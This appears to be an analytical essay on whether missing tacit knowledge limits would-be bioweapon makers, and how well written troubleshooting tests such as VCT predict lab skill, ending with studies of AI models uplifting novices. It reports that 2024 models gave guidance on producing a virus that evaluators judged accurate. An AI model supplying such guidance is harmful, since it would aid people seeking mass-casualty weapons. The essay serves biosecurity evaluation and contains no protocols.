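Much of the debate over AI and biological weapons is about whether missing know-how would stop an attacker with good instructions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argues from past programmes that it often would. Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon designed at a Russian institute. The institute sent detailed protocols and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan, but the plant needed five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the work to the new site then took three more years.

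The plant had the documents from the beginning and still needed the visitors, which is good evidence that the documents were not enough. It is weaker evidence about why, because the visitors may have supplied either hand skills or facts that nobody had thought to write down, as with the laser. Nobody, including the designers, knew in advance how to adapt the work to the new site, so a failure to pass on existing knowledge can't explain that part of the delay.

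The plant was also producing a weapon for a state, a more demanding goal than a small group might set itself. Jia and colleagues maintain that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, the Soviet example overstates the difficulty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that a biological agent is not yet a weapon, and that each later stage needs different skills. The Soviet example doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it doesn't show how little would have been enough to cause serious harm.

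Olvera makes a similar argument about non-state groups, using the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, but when it sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop, it harmed no one. Olvera concludes that the specialists lacked practical experience of the particular tasks.

The failure has other possible explanations. The researchers Marshall and Juelich, whose article Ovchinsky (Овчинский, 2026) summarises in Russian in *ИИ и биотерроризм*, suggest that the cult's scientifically educated members may have lacked the specific knowledge they needed. They also argue that the cult's secrecy and internal dynamics kept it from using the knowledge it did have. A reader of Olvera's essay blamed freakish incompetence, and pointed to the relatively successful attack by another religious group,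 the Rajneeshees, in 1984.

Poor hand skills, missing facts and bad management would all have produced the same harmless result. The difference matters for AI because a model could supply missing facts much more easily than trained hands or a functioning organisation. Pointing out that they had experts and still failed is therefore a weak argument unless we know what the experts lacked.

The wider record is also ambiguous. Hummel (2026) notes in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that terrorists after the September 11 attacks experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality. This could be because the work is very difficult or because few groups made a serious attempt.

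In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work and built an explosive. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about the paper, identifies him as Anders Breivik and adds that he had no formal scientific training and relied heavily on online information.

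Breivik's success shows that difficult technical work doesn't always require a mentor, but not that it can be done without practical know-how. According to the same post, his notes describe repeated troubleshooting and choices that depended on circumstances, so he seems to have acquired that know-how by himself. This fits SecureBio's view that beginners can learn much of what they need, but it doesn't show how many of them would.

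Brent and McKelvey also chose a case in which the person succeeded. People who try something similar and give up are much less likely to leave a detailed record, so one success shows that such work is possible but not how likely it is to succeed. The inference from chemistry to biology is also uncertain. Brent and McKelvey assert that Breivik's work was more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses, but complexity is only one source of difficulty. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination is usually negligible in chemistry but can multiply in biology.

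Their other evidence comes from conversations with three AI models from 2024, whose guidance on producing a virus they judged to be accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. But the conversations show only what the models could explain. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that untrained users can't recognise mistakes in a model's advice, and would struggle to carry out even perfect advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that models often gave novices incorrect advice in a 2025 laboratory trial, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle.

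Part of the disagreement is about what counts as tacit. Brent and McKelvey want to break tacit knowledge down into separate abilities that a model could explain in words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that analysts who do this keep only the part that was easy to put into words. The laser's short connection supports Brent and McKelvey, because a model could have explained it to anyone who asked. Their approach looks much less promising for knowledge that exists only while a team works together.

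A high VCT score means different things under the two views. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, diagnosis on paper is a small part of what an attacker would need, and a model that excels at it removes little of the difficulty. If SecureBio is right that manual skills take only weeks to learn, the same model could supply the diagnostic skill that would otherwise take years. The historical cases don't settle this, because neither shows what an untrained person can do with an expert adviser who communicates only in writing. The Soviet plant's advisers came in person, and Breivik had only web pages, with no one to answer his questions.

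## How much do protocols, reference lookup and colleagues add?

One defence of specialists who do badly on troubleshooting tests is that they don't need to know the answers, because when an experiment fails at work they can reread the protocol, search the literature or ask a colleague.

The virologists who averaged 22% on VCT could look things up online during the test. If outside help explains how they manage at work, it must be help they couldn't get from a web browser, or help with problems unlike those on the test.

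### Checklists in simulated emergencies

Experiments show that written aids can improve experts' work, though the evidence comes from medicine, not laboratories. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), 17 operating-room teams from three institutions worked through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest or massive bleeding. Each team handled a random half of its scenarios with crisis checklists and the other half from memory. Every team did better with the checklists, and overall the teams missed 6% of life-saving steps with them, compared with 23% from memory. After adjustment for institution, scenario, learning and fatigue, the checklists cut the risk of missing a step by 72% (95% confidence interval 58% to 82%).

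Such crises are common in large hospitals but can be rare for any one clinician, so they are a reasonable parallel to an unusual laboratory failure. A memory test would have understated what these teams could do with the right checklist. Colleagues alone were not enough, since the teams worked together in both conditions and still missed almost a quarter of the steps when working from memory. But the checklists were written for emergencies of this kind and presumably listed most of the steps that the researchers counted, whereas a virologist with a puzzling result usually has no such list.

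Staff in other simulations also performed better with a checklist or other aid. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, the plan for a hospital study, cites one in which staff in a simulated intensive care unit completed nine key items with a checklist and seven without. In another, staff on a simulated surgical ward missed 10% of critical steps with an aid and 33% without one.

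A larger trial found almost no benefit from checklists. In *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues (2021) studied 347 staff at 22 Swedish primary care centres in 100 simulated emergencies, each requiring five interventions. Teams left out at least one intervention in 16 of 45 simulations with checklists (36%) and 21 of 55 without (38%). Teams with checklists were significantly faster at only one of the ten interventions that the researchers timed, and with ten comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

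The video recordings suggest that the checklists did so little because telling teams which drug to give doesn't help much if they can't find it or work the injector. Teams used an adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly on 28 of 37 occasions, mostly because they left the cap on or held it upside down. They had trouble finding the glucose solution in 9 of 49 simulations.

Practice may have helped more. The median time to give oxygen fell from 186 seconds in the first scenario to 96 in the second, after staff had received feedback and a chance to handle the equipment. The scenarios differed and some staff took part in only one, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

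Operating-room teams probably know their equipment well and mainly need reminding of the steps. If that is why the two trials disagree, written aids help people most when they already have the practical skill, so a specialist would gain more from a good protocol than a beginner would.

### Exams with and without books

Exams offer a more direct comparison, because universities have set similar papers with and without reference materials. *STEM exam performance* (Mizori, Sadiq and colleagues, 2024) combined eight studies of university students and found that scores averaged 5.9 points out of 100 higher in open-book exams (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.0). Results varied widely between studies, and three found no significant difference. *Effects of Transition from Closed-Book to Open-Book Assessment on Students' Scores* cites an earlier review of medical education in which most of the data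 also showed no significant difference.

One of the larger effects comes from Imperial College London, which had to move its medical exams online during the pandemic. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) compared 320 second-year students who took a closed-book exam in 2019 with 337 who took the next year's exam with free use of the internet. The average score rose from 72.1% to 85.7%, so students got about half as many questions wrong.

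Internet access raised students' average scores by 16 points on questions that only required remembering a fact and by 14 points on questions that required understanding or application. The researchers had predicted a larger gain on the fact questions, but the difference was only 2 points.

Some of the improvement may not come from lookup. The two exam papers had only 16 questions in common, and nobody supervised the students who took the exam at home. When the same medical school made its final-year exam open-book, the median mark did not change. That exam dealt more with clinical reasoning, where it is less obvious what to search for.

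Access to references seems to add between 0 and about 14 points to scores on an ordinary exam. It is harder to know whether exams with or without references better reflect ability at work. Mizori and colleagues found no data on whether professionals who have memorised more perform better than those who are good at searching.

### Questions that a search can't answer

Imperial's examiners wrote the 2020 paper before they knew that students would have a search engine, so they did not choose questions that would be hard to look up. By contrast, SecureBio's search filter for VCT removed the questions on which internet access helps most, so it is not surprising that virologists did poorly on the remaining questions even with internet access.

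Such a score can correspond to different success rates in ordinary work, depending on how many everyday problems a quick search can solve. Suppose a specialist runs into 100 problems in a year and a search would solve 70 of them. If the specialist can solve 22% of the other 30 alone, that adds about 7, for a total of 77. A test made only from those 30 hard problems would give a score of 22%. Now suppose a search would solve only 20 of the 100. At the same 22% rate on the other 80, the specialist would solve about 38 problems in total, and a test made from those 80 would also give a score of 22%.

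These numbers are invented, but a specialist who copes well and one who is stuck most of the time could get the same score. Nobody appears to have measured what share of problems in virology can be solved by looking up the answer, but evidence from neighbouring fields suggests it may be lower than an outsider would guess.

### What published methods leave out

A search can find only what someone has written down, and scientists leave a lot out. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. The team could not design a complete protocol for any of the experiments from the published paper alone (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*).

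The result of zero out of 193 is less bad than it sounds, because even minor omissions, such as a missing catalogue number, counted against a paper. The team needed few or some clarifications for 94 experiments and moderate, strong or extreme clarification for the other 99. In one of the worst cases, the paper left out quantities, the timing of measurements and how the researchers had calculated their results.

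The team then asked the original authors for help, as those who defend low scores recommend. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help or never replied. One response to a request for details was that "a standard procedure was used". The amount of clarification the team needed explains little of this variation, since its correlation with helpfulness was only -0.20.

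Researchers' own lab colleagues are probably more forthcoming than strangers whose findings they are checking. But if nobody nearby has used a technique, strangers may be the only people to ask.

Better protocols did not remove the difficulty either. The team wrote detailed protocols for 87 experiments, had them peer reviewed and started work on 76. Of these, 51 (67%) needed changes at the bench, and the team could make all the necessary changes in only 21. It completed 50 experiments.

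Errington and colleagues offer several explanations for failed replications. The protocol may have omitted something, the replicating laboratory may have departed from it without noticing, or the original result may have depended on an unidentified factor. Some of the original findings may also have been wrong, in which case a more detailed protocol would not have helped.

The project team also had a stricter task than most researchers, because they aimed to copy the original experiments faithfully. A scientist who only needs a technique to work can fill gaps in a protocol with their laboratory's usual methods. The team sometimes had to do this too. For example, one paper gave no detailed protocol for producing tumours, so they used the replicating laboratory's standard approach. A troubleshooting test is partly meant to measure how well a specialist can fill such gaps.

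Missing methodological details are probably not unique to cancer research. *Promoting reusable and open methods and protocols (PRO-MaP) can improve methodological reporting* describes them as a frequent problem across the life sciences. *Shortcut citations in the methods section* found that only 44% of biology journals explicitly tell authors to give enough detail for others to reproduce an experiment.

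A VCT question can therefore be impossible to look up simply because it concerns a common difficulty that nobody has published. This weakens the argument that specialists fail only on unusual problems, at least for techniques that are new to them. For techniques they use every week, their laboratory already has its own protocol, which fills most of the gaps in published methods.

### A year to find one difference

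Even experts who share a protocol and talk to each other can take a long time to find out why their results differ. David Crotty's *Reproducible Research* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2014) describes a collaboration between Mina Bissell's breast cancer laboratory in California and a group in Boston. Both groups used the same protocol to break down the same breast tissue and sort the cells by type, but they could not get their results to match. After a year of checking every part of the process, they traced the discrepancy to how fast each laboratory stirred the tissue.

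One reader of Crotty's post thought an independent laboratory would have seen the difference immediately by comparing the two protocols. Another replied that the written protocols did not show the difference, and the groups found it only when they did the experiment side by side.

People publish stories like this because they are striking, so a year-long delay is presumably not typical. Crotty suspects that many researchers would have given up sooner, and those cases leave no record. Still, the example suggests that specialists can't always get an answer by asking colleagues. Each group could consult the other, but neither had the answer for a year. Both would probably have got this question wrong on a written test.

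In a more systematic study, *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays*, Niepel, Hafner and colleagues (2019) gave five research centres identical cells, drugs and growth supplements, along with a detailed protocol for measuring how the cells responded to cancer drugs. The centres' first estimates of a drug's potency still differed by up to 200-fold.

One centre then investigated why the results differed. Differences between centres using the same stock of cells mattered more than genetic differences between stocks, which the researchers had expected to matter a great deal. One cause was that a centre had replaced direct cell counting with a common commercial test, which gave a different answer for some drugs. Another was that a centre had used image software that counted dead cells as living.

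The specialists solved the problem although their first diagnosis was wrong. On a troubleshooting test, they would have lost marks for the diagnosis and received no credit for what they did next.

What they learned was also easy to pass on. Two years later, a newly recruited technician with no experience of the method got results indistinguishable from the earlier ones. This shows how much a protocol can add once a group has found out which details matter. It doesn't show that a beginner could succeed with the document alone, because the technician had training and worked in the same laboratory, with machines that dispensed the drugs and washed the plates.

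### What a solitary test measures

Specialists in a laboratory can draw on what they know, what they can look up, and what their colleagues know collectively. A timed test that someone takes alone without references measures only what that person knows and can work out from it. If the test allows internet access, the score also reflects what the person can find and understand in the time available. VCT's search filter removes most of what can be looked up, so its score depends mainly on what the person already knows. Specialists may search better than the non-experts behind that filter, but evidently not by enough to do well.

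A laboratory's collective knowledge includes its protocols, its records of past failures and what colleagues remember. A test that people take alone measures almost none of this. OpenAI's consensus scores measure what several people know together, but not what is in their laboratories' protocols and records.

Researchers could measure each contribution by giving the same questions to comparable groups of specialists working alone offline, alone with the internet, or with their usual colleagues and files. A final group could also run one further experiment before answering. The experiment would probably help a great deal with hard problems, since neither Bissell's laboratory nor the five centres found the solution by looking it up or asking. In the cancer project, an average of 90 weeks passed between the start of laboratory work and the delivery of the final data, which leaves plenty of time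 to correct early mistakes.

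## Among people, do written scores predict hands-on performance?

No study appears to have compared virologists' written scores with their lab work, but researchers have made similar comparisons for soldiers, employees, doctors and science students. In most of these groups, people with higher written scores do somewhat better at the practical work. The link is rarely strong, and it almost disappears in some groups of trained people.

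### Soldiers who took both kinds of test

The US armed forces use a written entrance test to decide which jobs recruits can do. For years they checked this test against training grades, which came mainly from other written tests. In the 1980s they set up the Job Performance Measurement Project to find out whether the entrance test also predicted how well people did their jobs. Service members carried out tasks from their own jobs, such as repairing a radio, while a trained observer recorded which steps they got right.

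In many jobs they also took a written test of job knowledge. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a review of the project, lists the correlation between written and hands-on scores for 16 jobs. The correlations range from 0.35 for Army mechanics to 0.61 for Marine machine-gunners, with a median of about 0.47.

This is probably the best evidence from any occupation, because the written tests covered the jobs people were doing and observers watched them work. In all nine Army jobs, written scores correlated more strongly with hands-on performance than managers' job-specific ratings did, and no rating correlation exceeded 0.28.

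How well a written test predicts hands-on performance depends heavily on what it covers. For the nine Army jobs, the median correlation with hands-on performance was 0.44 for tests of job knowledge, 0.37 for tests of what soldiers had learned in training, and 0.25 for the general entrance test. VCT's questions come from virologists' own laboratory experience, so it is presumably closer to a job-knowledge test than to a general one.

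How well written scores predict performance also depends on the task. Among Marine riflemen, general technical aptitude had a correlation of 0.51 with land navigation, 0.13 with live rifle fire and 0.02 with throwing hand grenades. Written tests seem to predict performance much better on tasks that depend on reasoning than on tasks that depend on practiced manual skill. If laboratory work is similar, a written test should predict how well someone diagnoses a failed experiment better than how well they carry out an experiment.

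The Air Force tried a format between written and hands-on tests, in which interviewers asked people to explain how they would do a task, sometimes with the equipment in front of them. The correlation with hands-on performance was 0.81 for air traffic controllers, whose work is mostly talking and deciding, but 0.54 for jet engine mechanics. A virologist's work has elements of both jobs.

### Correcting for luck

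These correlations understate the link between knowledge and skill, because both scores are partly luck. Someone may happen to know the answers on one written test, or have a bad day when the observer is watching. A test's *reliability* measures how free its scores are from this kind of luck. It is 1 if repeating the test would put people in the same order with the same gaps between them, and 0 if the scores are pure chance.

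To estimate the correlation without this noise, they divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. For Navy machinist's mates in the engine room, the observed correlation was 0.43. The hands-on test had a reliability of 0.72, and the National Research Council assumed 0.85 for the written test. The square root of 0.72 × 0.85 is 0.78, so the estimated correlation is 0.43 divided by 0.78, or 0.55.

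The 0.55 figure estimates the correlation between underlying knowledge and underlying skill. But anyone judging a specialist has only a written test score, which partly reflects luck, so it makes more sense to correct only for noise in the hands-on test. That gives 0.43/√0.72, or about 0.51.

Hands-on tests are often noisier than written ones because there is rarely time for more than a few tasks. When Marine riflemen repeated their tasks, reliability was 0.73 for land navigation but only 0.27 for first aid and 0.20 for one of the machine-gun tasks. (Noise doesn't explain why aptitude failed to predict grenade throwing, since correcting for noise only raises the correlation from 0.02 to 0.04.) One failed experiment is therefore weak evidence that a scientist with a high written score lacks practical skill.

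Large corrections deserve suspicion. The psychologist John Hunter estimated a correlation as high as 0.80 between job knowledge and performance on samples of work, after correcting for both unreliability and the narrow range of people tested. Hunter expected a high figure because he assumed that knowing how to do something and being able to do it are much the same, which is close to the view Ryle attacked. The National Research Council objected that the corrections were substantial and depended on strong assumptions.

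A small study of medical students shows how much a corrected correlation can depend on the choice of reliability estimate. In *A brief peer-assessed OSCE for evaluating undergraduate abdominal ultrasound training* (2026), 79 students took a knowledge test and then performed ultrasound examinations at separate stations while their peers marked them. Knowledge and performance correlated at 0.38. The items within each station were fairly consistent, and a correction based on that consistency would raise the correlation to about 0.55. But scores at the different stations correlated at only 0.14, so a student who did well at one had little advantage at the other. A correction based on this much lower consistency would raise the correlation between knowledge and performance to about 0.92.

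From the same data, one correction suggests a moderate link between knowledge and skill, while the other suggests that they are nearly identical. The uncorrected figure of 0.38 is a better guide to how well this knowledge test predicted this practical test.

### Employees and the effect of a narrow range

Employers have collected far more data than the armed forces, but they seldom measure hands-on performance directly. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined decades of research on how well selection methods predict overall job performance, and concluded that earlier reviewers had overestimated many of the correlations, typically by 0.10 to 0.20.

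*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), a follow-up by the same team, compares the team's estimates with those of an influential 1998 review. The estimate for job-knowledge tests fell from 0.48 to 0.40, and the estimate for work samples, in which people carry out part of the job, fell from 0.54 to 0.33.

Written tests of job knowledge predict job performance better than samples of the job do, which seems odd, but the difference may not mean much because results vary between workplaces. About 80% of the correlations should fall between 0.23 and 0.57 for job-knowledge tests, and between 0.21 and 0.45 for work samples. Overall job performance is also much broader than hands-on skill. It can include teamwork and conduct, and researchers often rely on a manager's rating, which in the Army was only weakly related to what soldiers could do under observation.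 These estimates are good evidence that knowledgeable people tend to be valued employees, but weaker evidence that they are more skilled at hands-on work.

The team lowered the estimates mainly because earlier reviewers had overcorrected for *range restriction*, the weakening of a correlation when everyone measured has a similar level of ability. For example, height predicts success at basketball well in the general population, but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

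Suppose that in a broad population, written and hands-on scores have a correlation of 0.60. Hands-on scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points. Part of this spread goes along with written scores and has a standard deviation of 0.60 × 10, or 6 points. The rest comes from everything the written test misses, such as dexterity, patience and luck, and has a standard deviation of 8 points. (The two parts combine as squares, and 6² + 8² = 10².)

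Now suppose we test only specialists, whose written scores are half as spread out. The part that goes along with written scores shrinks from 6 points to 3, but the other part is still 8. The total is √(3² + 8²), or about 8.5 points, and the correlation is 3/8.5, or about 0.35.

Among specialists, an extra mark on the written test is still associated with the same average gain in bench performance. But their marks vary less, so other factors account for a larger share of the differences in how well they work.

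Measurement error weakens the observed correlation further. If the true correlation is 0.35 and the two tests are as reliable as those for the machinist's mates, researchers would observe about 0.27 on average. They would need about 100 specialists to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation that small. OpenAI's baselines of 12 and 19 PhD scientists were far too small for this, though OpenAI did not collect them for that purpose.

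Range restriction may not explain a weak result. Reviewers before Sackett and colleagues took large corrections from studies of applicants and applied them to studies of people already in the job, which make up about 80% of the total. The correction in those studies should usually be small, because employers had hired people for many reasons that had little to do with the test. Sackett and colleagues calculate that restriction matters in such a group mainly when the original selection measure correlated above 0.70 with the test and employers hired at most one applicant in ten. Other researchers dispute how rare this is.

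A career in virology probably meets both conditions if the comparison is with the general public. Far fewer than one person in ten becomes a virologist, and virologists know much more virology than other people. It is less clear that virologists have a narrow range compared with other biologists. Without VCT scores from a broader group, we can't tell how much narrower the specialists' range is, so the factor of one half in the example is an assumption.

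### Doctors and medical students

Medicine is a closer parallel to laboratory science, because doctors have passed several rounds of selection and learn much of their work by doing it. Medical schools also use a standard practical exam, the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students move between stations and perform a task at each while an examiner marks them.

The largest samples come from *An examination of the relationship between clinical skills examination performance and performance on USMLE* (2003), which compares results on a practical exam with those on Step 2 of the US medical licensing exam, a multiple-choice test. *Preparedness and performance in pediatric assessment* (2026), a French comparison, covers two whole classes of fifth-year students. Napier and colleagues (2009) compared scores on a written resuscitation test with performance in a simulated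 emergency for a large group of mostly doctors and nurses. *Correlation of Simulation Examination to Written Test Scores for Advanced Cardiac Life Support Testing* (2015) makes the same comparison for a small group of medical students.

The most negative results come from *Are United States Medical Licensing Exam Step 1 and 2 Scores Valid Measures...?* (McGaghie, Cohen and Wayne, 2011), which combined nine reports on 393 students and trainee doctors, nearly all from one university. It compared their licensing scores with their carefully marked performance of clinical skills such as inserting a catheter or recognising heart sounds.

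| Written test | Practical measure | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam, Step 2 | Clinical skills exam | 6,372 international graduates and 858 US students | 0.16 to 0.38 |
| Paediatrics exam | OSCE | 345 and 492 French students | 0.29 and 0.21 |
| Ultrasound knowledge test | OSCE | 79 students | 0.38 |
| Resuscitation test | Simulated emergency | 537, mostly doctors and nurses | 0.34 |
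| Resuscitation test | Simulated emergency | 19 US medical students | 0.48 |
| US licensing exam, Step 1 | Specific clinical skills | Groups of 12 to 117 | -0.05 to 0.29 (median 0.02) |
| US licensing exam, Step 2 | Specific clinical skills | Groups of 12 to 90 | -0.16 to 0.24 (median 0.18) |

Most of these correlations are between 0.2 and 0.4, a little lower than those in the armed forces. In the French results, for example, 45% of the students in the top third on the written exam were also in the top third on the practical exam. If the two exams were unrelated, about a third would have been.

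McGaghie and colleagues conclude that licensing scores are not correlated with clinical skill and that hospitals should stop using them to choose trainees. Some of their groups are too small to rule out a correlation. For the 40 trainees who performed a procedure to drain fluid from around the lungs, the correlation with Step 2 was 0.18, but the true value could plausibly range from about -0.14 to 0.47. The two highest correlations with Step 1, 0.29 and 0.21, came from groups of 18 and 12.

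The results from their larger groups are harder to dismiss. Step 1 scores correlated with practical marks at -0.04 among 117 students who examined hearts and at 0.08 among 90 trainees who inserted catheters. A correlation as high as the lowest one in the armed forces would very probably have shown up in groups of this size. Noise in the practical marks can't explain the low correlations either, because correcting for it barely changes them.

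The most likely explanation is that a licensing exam covers medicine as a whole, and there is little reason to expect someone who knows more medicine to be better at inserting one type of catheter. Range restriction may also play a part, because everyone had already got into medical school. A troubleshooting test for one laboratory technique should predict hands-on performance better, but a broad biology test might not.

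The resuscitation results appear to disagree, but of the three studies, only the one by Napier and colleagues was large enough to give a reasonably precise estimate. Rodgers, Bhanji and McKee, in *Written evaluation is not a predictor for skills performance* (2010), tested 34 nursing students and found no significant correlation between their written and practical results. However, if the true correlation were 0.34, as Napier and colleagues found in a group sixteen times as large, a study of 34 people would find no significant correlation about half the time. The correlation of 0.48 from 19 medical students is just as uncertain and may be too high.

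Training can also strengthen the correlation between written and practical scores. In *Use of the OSCE in assessing performance in first aid of high school students* (2026), the two had little or no correlation before a first-aid course, probably because fewer than a fifth of the students had any earlier training, so there was little skill for a written test to predict. Immediately after the course, the correlation was moderate for both resuscitation and helping someone who is choking.

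Six months later, the correlation was weak for resuscitation and had disappeared for choking. The students had retained 60% of their written knowledge, 68.5% of their resuscitation skill and 80% of their skill at treating choking. A practising scientist might also forget the reasons behind a technique while remaining good at it, and would then do worse on a written test than at the bench. But these were teenagers tested on very simple skills, so the comparison with scientists is limited.

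These practical exams don't measure how doctors perform afterwards in practice. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (2007), Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues followed 3,424 Canadian doctors for 2 to 12 years of practice and counted the patient complaints that regulators investigated and upheld as worth keeping on file.

Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication with patients in the practical exam later had a 38% higher rate of complaints (95% confidence interval 18% to 61%), according to Patient Care's *MDs with Poor Communication Skills Prime Targets for Patient Complaints*. Wellbery notes in *Tips from Other Journals* that the multiple-choice score was related to the total number of complaints, but not to complaints about communication or quality of care.

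So the written score predicted part of a doctor's career, but apparently not the part closest to practical skill. Licensing had not removed the differences between these doctors, since their written scores still spanned about four standard deviations (Medical Council of Canada, 2009). However, complaints are a crude measure of competence. Patients may not notice a technical mistake, and they may complain about a skilled doctor who is rude.

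### England's separate grade for practical work

England changed how it assesses practical work in its science A-levels, the exams that most students take before university. In courses taught since September 2015, the main grade has come from written exams, with at least 15% of the marks for questions about practical work. Teachers watch students do at least 12 practical activities and award a separate pass, which does not affect the grade.

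Critics, including the Wellcome Trust and the Gatsby Foundation, feared that schools would neglect practical work if it no longer counted towards the grade. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, tested this by measuring the laboratory skills of new science undergraduates before their university teaching began. Cadwallader's *The impact of qualification reform on the practical skills of A level science students* reports the results for students who took A levels under the old system and started university in 2016, and for those who took them under the new system and started in 2017 or 2018.

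The students worked through five or six tasks, such as using a microscope or building a circuit, while an assessor recorded which criteria they met. In biology, students met an average of 37% of the criteria in 2016, 44% in 2017 and 47% in 2018. In chemistry, the average went from 66% to 70% and back to 66%, and in physics it stayed at about 60%. After adjusting for grades and university, Cadwallader found an improvement in biology and no clear change in the other two subjects.

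Removing practical work from the grade did no apparent harm, but the old grades had already involved little or no direct observation of practical skill. Students had carried out set tasks and then answered written questions about them. The reform therefore can't show what would happen if written exams replaced observed practical work.

The grades predicted laboratory skill poorly. In biology, students met only 2 percentage points more of the criteria for each extra grade. A student with the top grade, A*, would on average meet about 8 points more than one with a D, a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. In chemistry, the grade did not predict performance statistically significantly. In physics, it did so only when Cadwallader left out two universities that had missed the final year.

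Several things could have weakened the link. Most of the chemistry students had an A or A*, which left little variation in grades. Everyone in the sample had gone on to study science at university, and students who lacked confidence in the laboratory may have declined to take part. The statistical model also adjusted for students' results in all their A-levels, so the estimate for each subject's grade leaves out any ability that also shows up in their other grades.

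On the hands-on test, biology students at one university met 19 percentage points more of the criteria than students with similar grades at another, a far bigger gap than that between students with an A* and those with a D. Perhaps some universities attract students with better practical skills, but Cadwallader thinks it very possible that assessors at different universities applied different standards. If the assessors did differ this much, practical tests need nearly as much scrutiny as written ones before anyone uses them to judge written tests.

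In Paper 4 of the same series, Cadwallader examined the written questions about practical work, using results from more than 120,000 exam entries in 2017. These questions did not appear to measure anything distinct. Students who did well on them also did well on the rest of the paper, and students who had failed to get the separate practical pass did no worse on them than others with the same overall grade.

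This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because 99% of entries received the practical pass, and the few students who didn't included some with personal or administrative problems. The first result is more informative. A question can describe an experiment and still measure mainly general knowledge of the subject. VCT does much more to avoid this, but its focus on laboratory work doesn't guarantee that it measures laboratory skill.

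### What a low score says about one specialist

Suppose that a virologist scores 15% on a troubleshooting test and a colleague scores 30%. If written and hands-on scores correlate at 0.60, and both follow a bell curve, the person with the higher written score will also be better at the bench in about 70% of such pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The figure falls to 61% with a correlation of 0.35, as in the example of the narrower group, and to 59% with the 0.27 that researchers would observe using imperfect tests.

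These percentages are averages over all pairs, and the prediction is more reliable when the gap in scores is bigger. The test should therefore be much better at telling virologists from people with no training, because those groups differ enormously in both knowledge and skill. The differences among virologists are small enough that dexterity, care and luck can outweigh them. This means a test can correlate strongly with skill across a whole population and still be nearly useless for ranking specialists.

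The National Research Council gives a made-up example of 400 workers whose written scores and job performance have a correlation of 0.40, a level it describes as not unusual. Of the 100 workers with low scores, 47 do their job unacceptably, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. An employer choosing among many applicants would find this test very useful. But anyone who assumed that a particular low scorer was bad at the job would be wrong more often than right, because 53 of the 100 do it adequately or better, and 13 of those are above average.

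A correlation also doesn't show what score is good enough. If every virologist scored ten points lower on VCT, the correlation with their bench work would stay the same. The specialists' average of 22% is therefore compatible with a strong link to practical skill, a weak one or none. To interpret that average, researchers would need to know how often people who score 22% get their experiments to work, compared with people who score 10% or 50%.

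The same is true of hands-on tests. Even the best group of biology undergraduates met fewer than half of Ofqual's criteria, but Cadwallader warns against reading much into this because nobody had designed the tasks to be of any particular difficulty. SecureBio likewise did not design VCT so that a competent virologist would reach a certain mark.

Experience may be a poor substitute for a test score. Evaluators often choose experts by qualifications and years of work, but Sackett and colleagues estimate the correlation between years of experience and overall job performance at only 0.07. When 49 general practitioners and 47 trainees took a written and a practical test of the same clinical skills, the two groups had similar average scores on each test. Individuals who did well on one test still tended to do well on the other.

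In a comparison of more than 7,000 people in the armed forces, by contrast, average hands-on scores rose steadily with time in the job. Most of that comparison covers the first three years, when people presumably learn fastest. VCT's experts averaged almost six years of research experience, so another year may have made little difference to their skill. If so, their experience would be a fair sign that they can do the work, but a poor way to tell which of them does it best.

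## What happens on paper when people are given a high-scoring model?

People usually gain laboratory knowledge and skill together, over years of lab work, which is partly why written and hands-on scores correlate at all. An AI model can supply the knowledge without that experience. Several research teams have given people a model, set them written biology problems and marked their answers.

### Novices who outscored virologists

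*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could consult several leading models with novices who had only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran the study together, using eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, took the written tests, using models for some questions and only the internet for others. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the coding and design tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours.

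Novices with models were roughly three and a half times as accurate as those without, averaging just over 17% compared with about 5%. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a little larger because it is a ratio of odds.

On VCT, novices averaged 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while the virologists scored 22%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in working with pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, while specialists scored 31.0%. Novices with models beat the specialists on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology techniques, specialists scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%.

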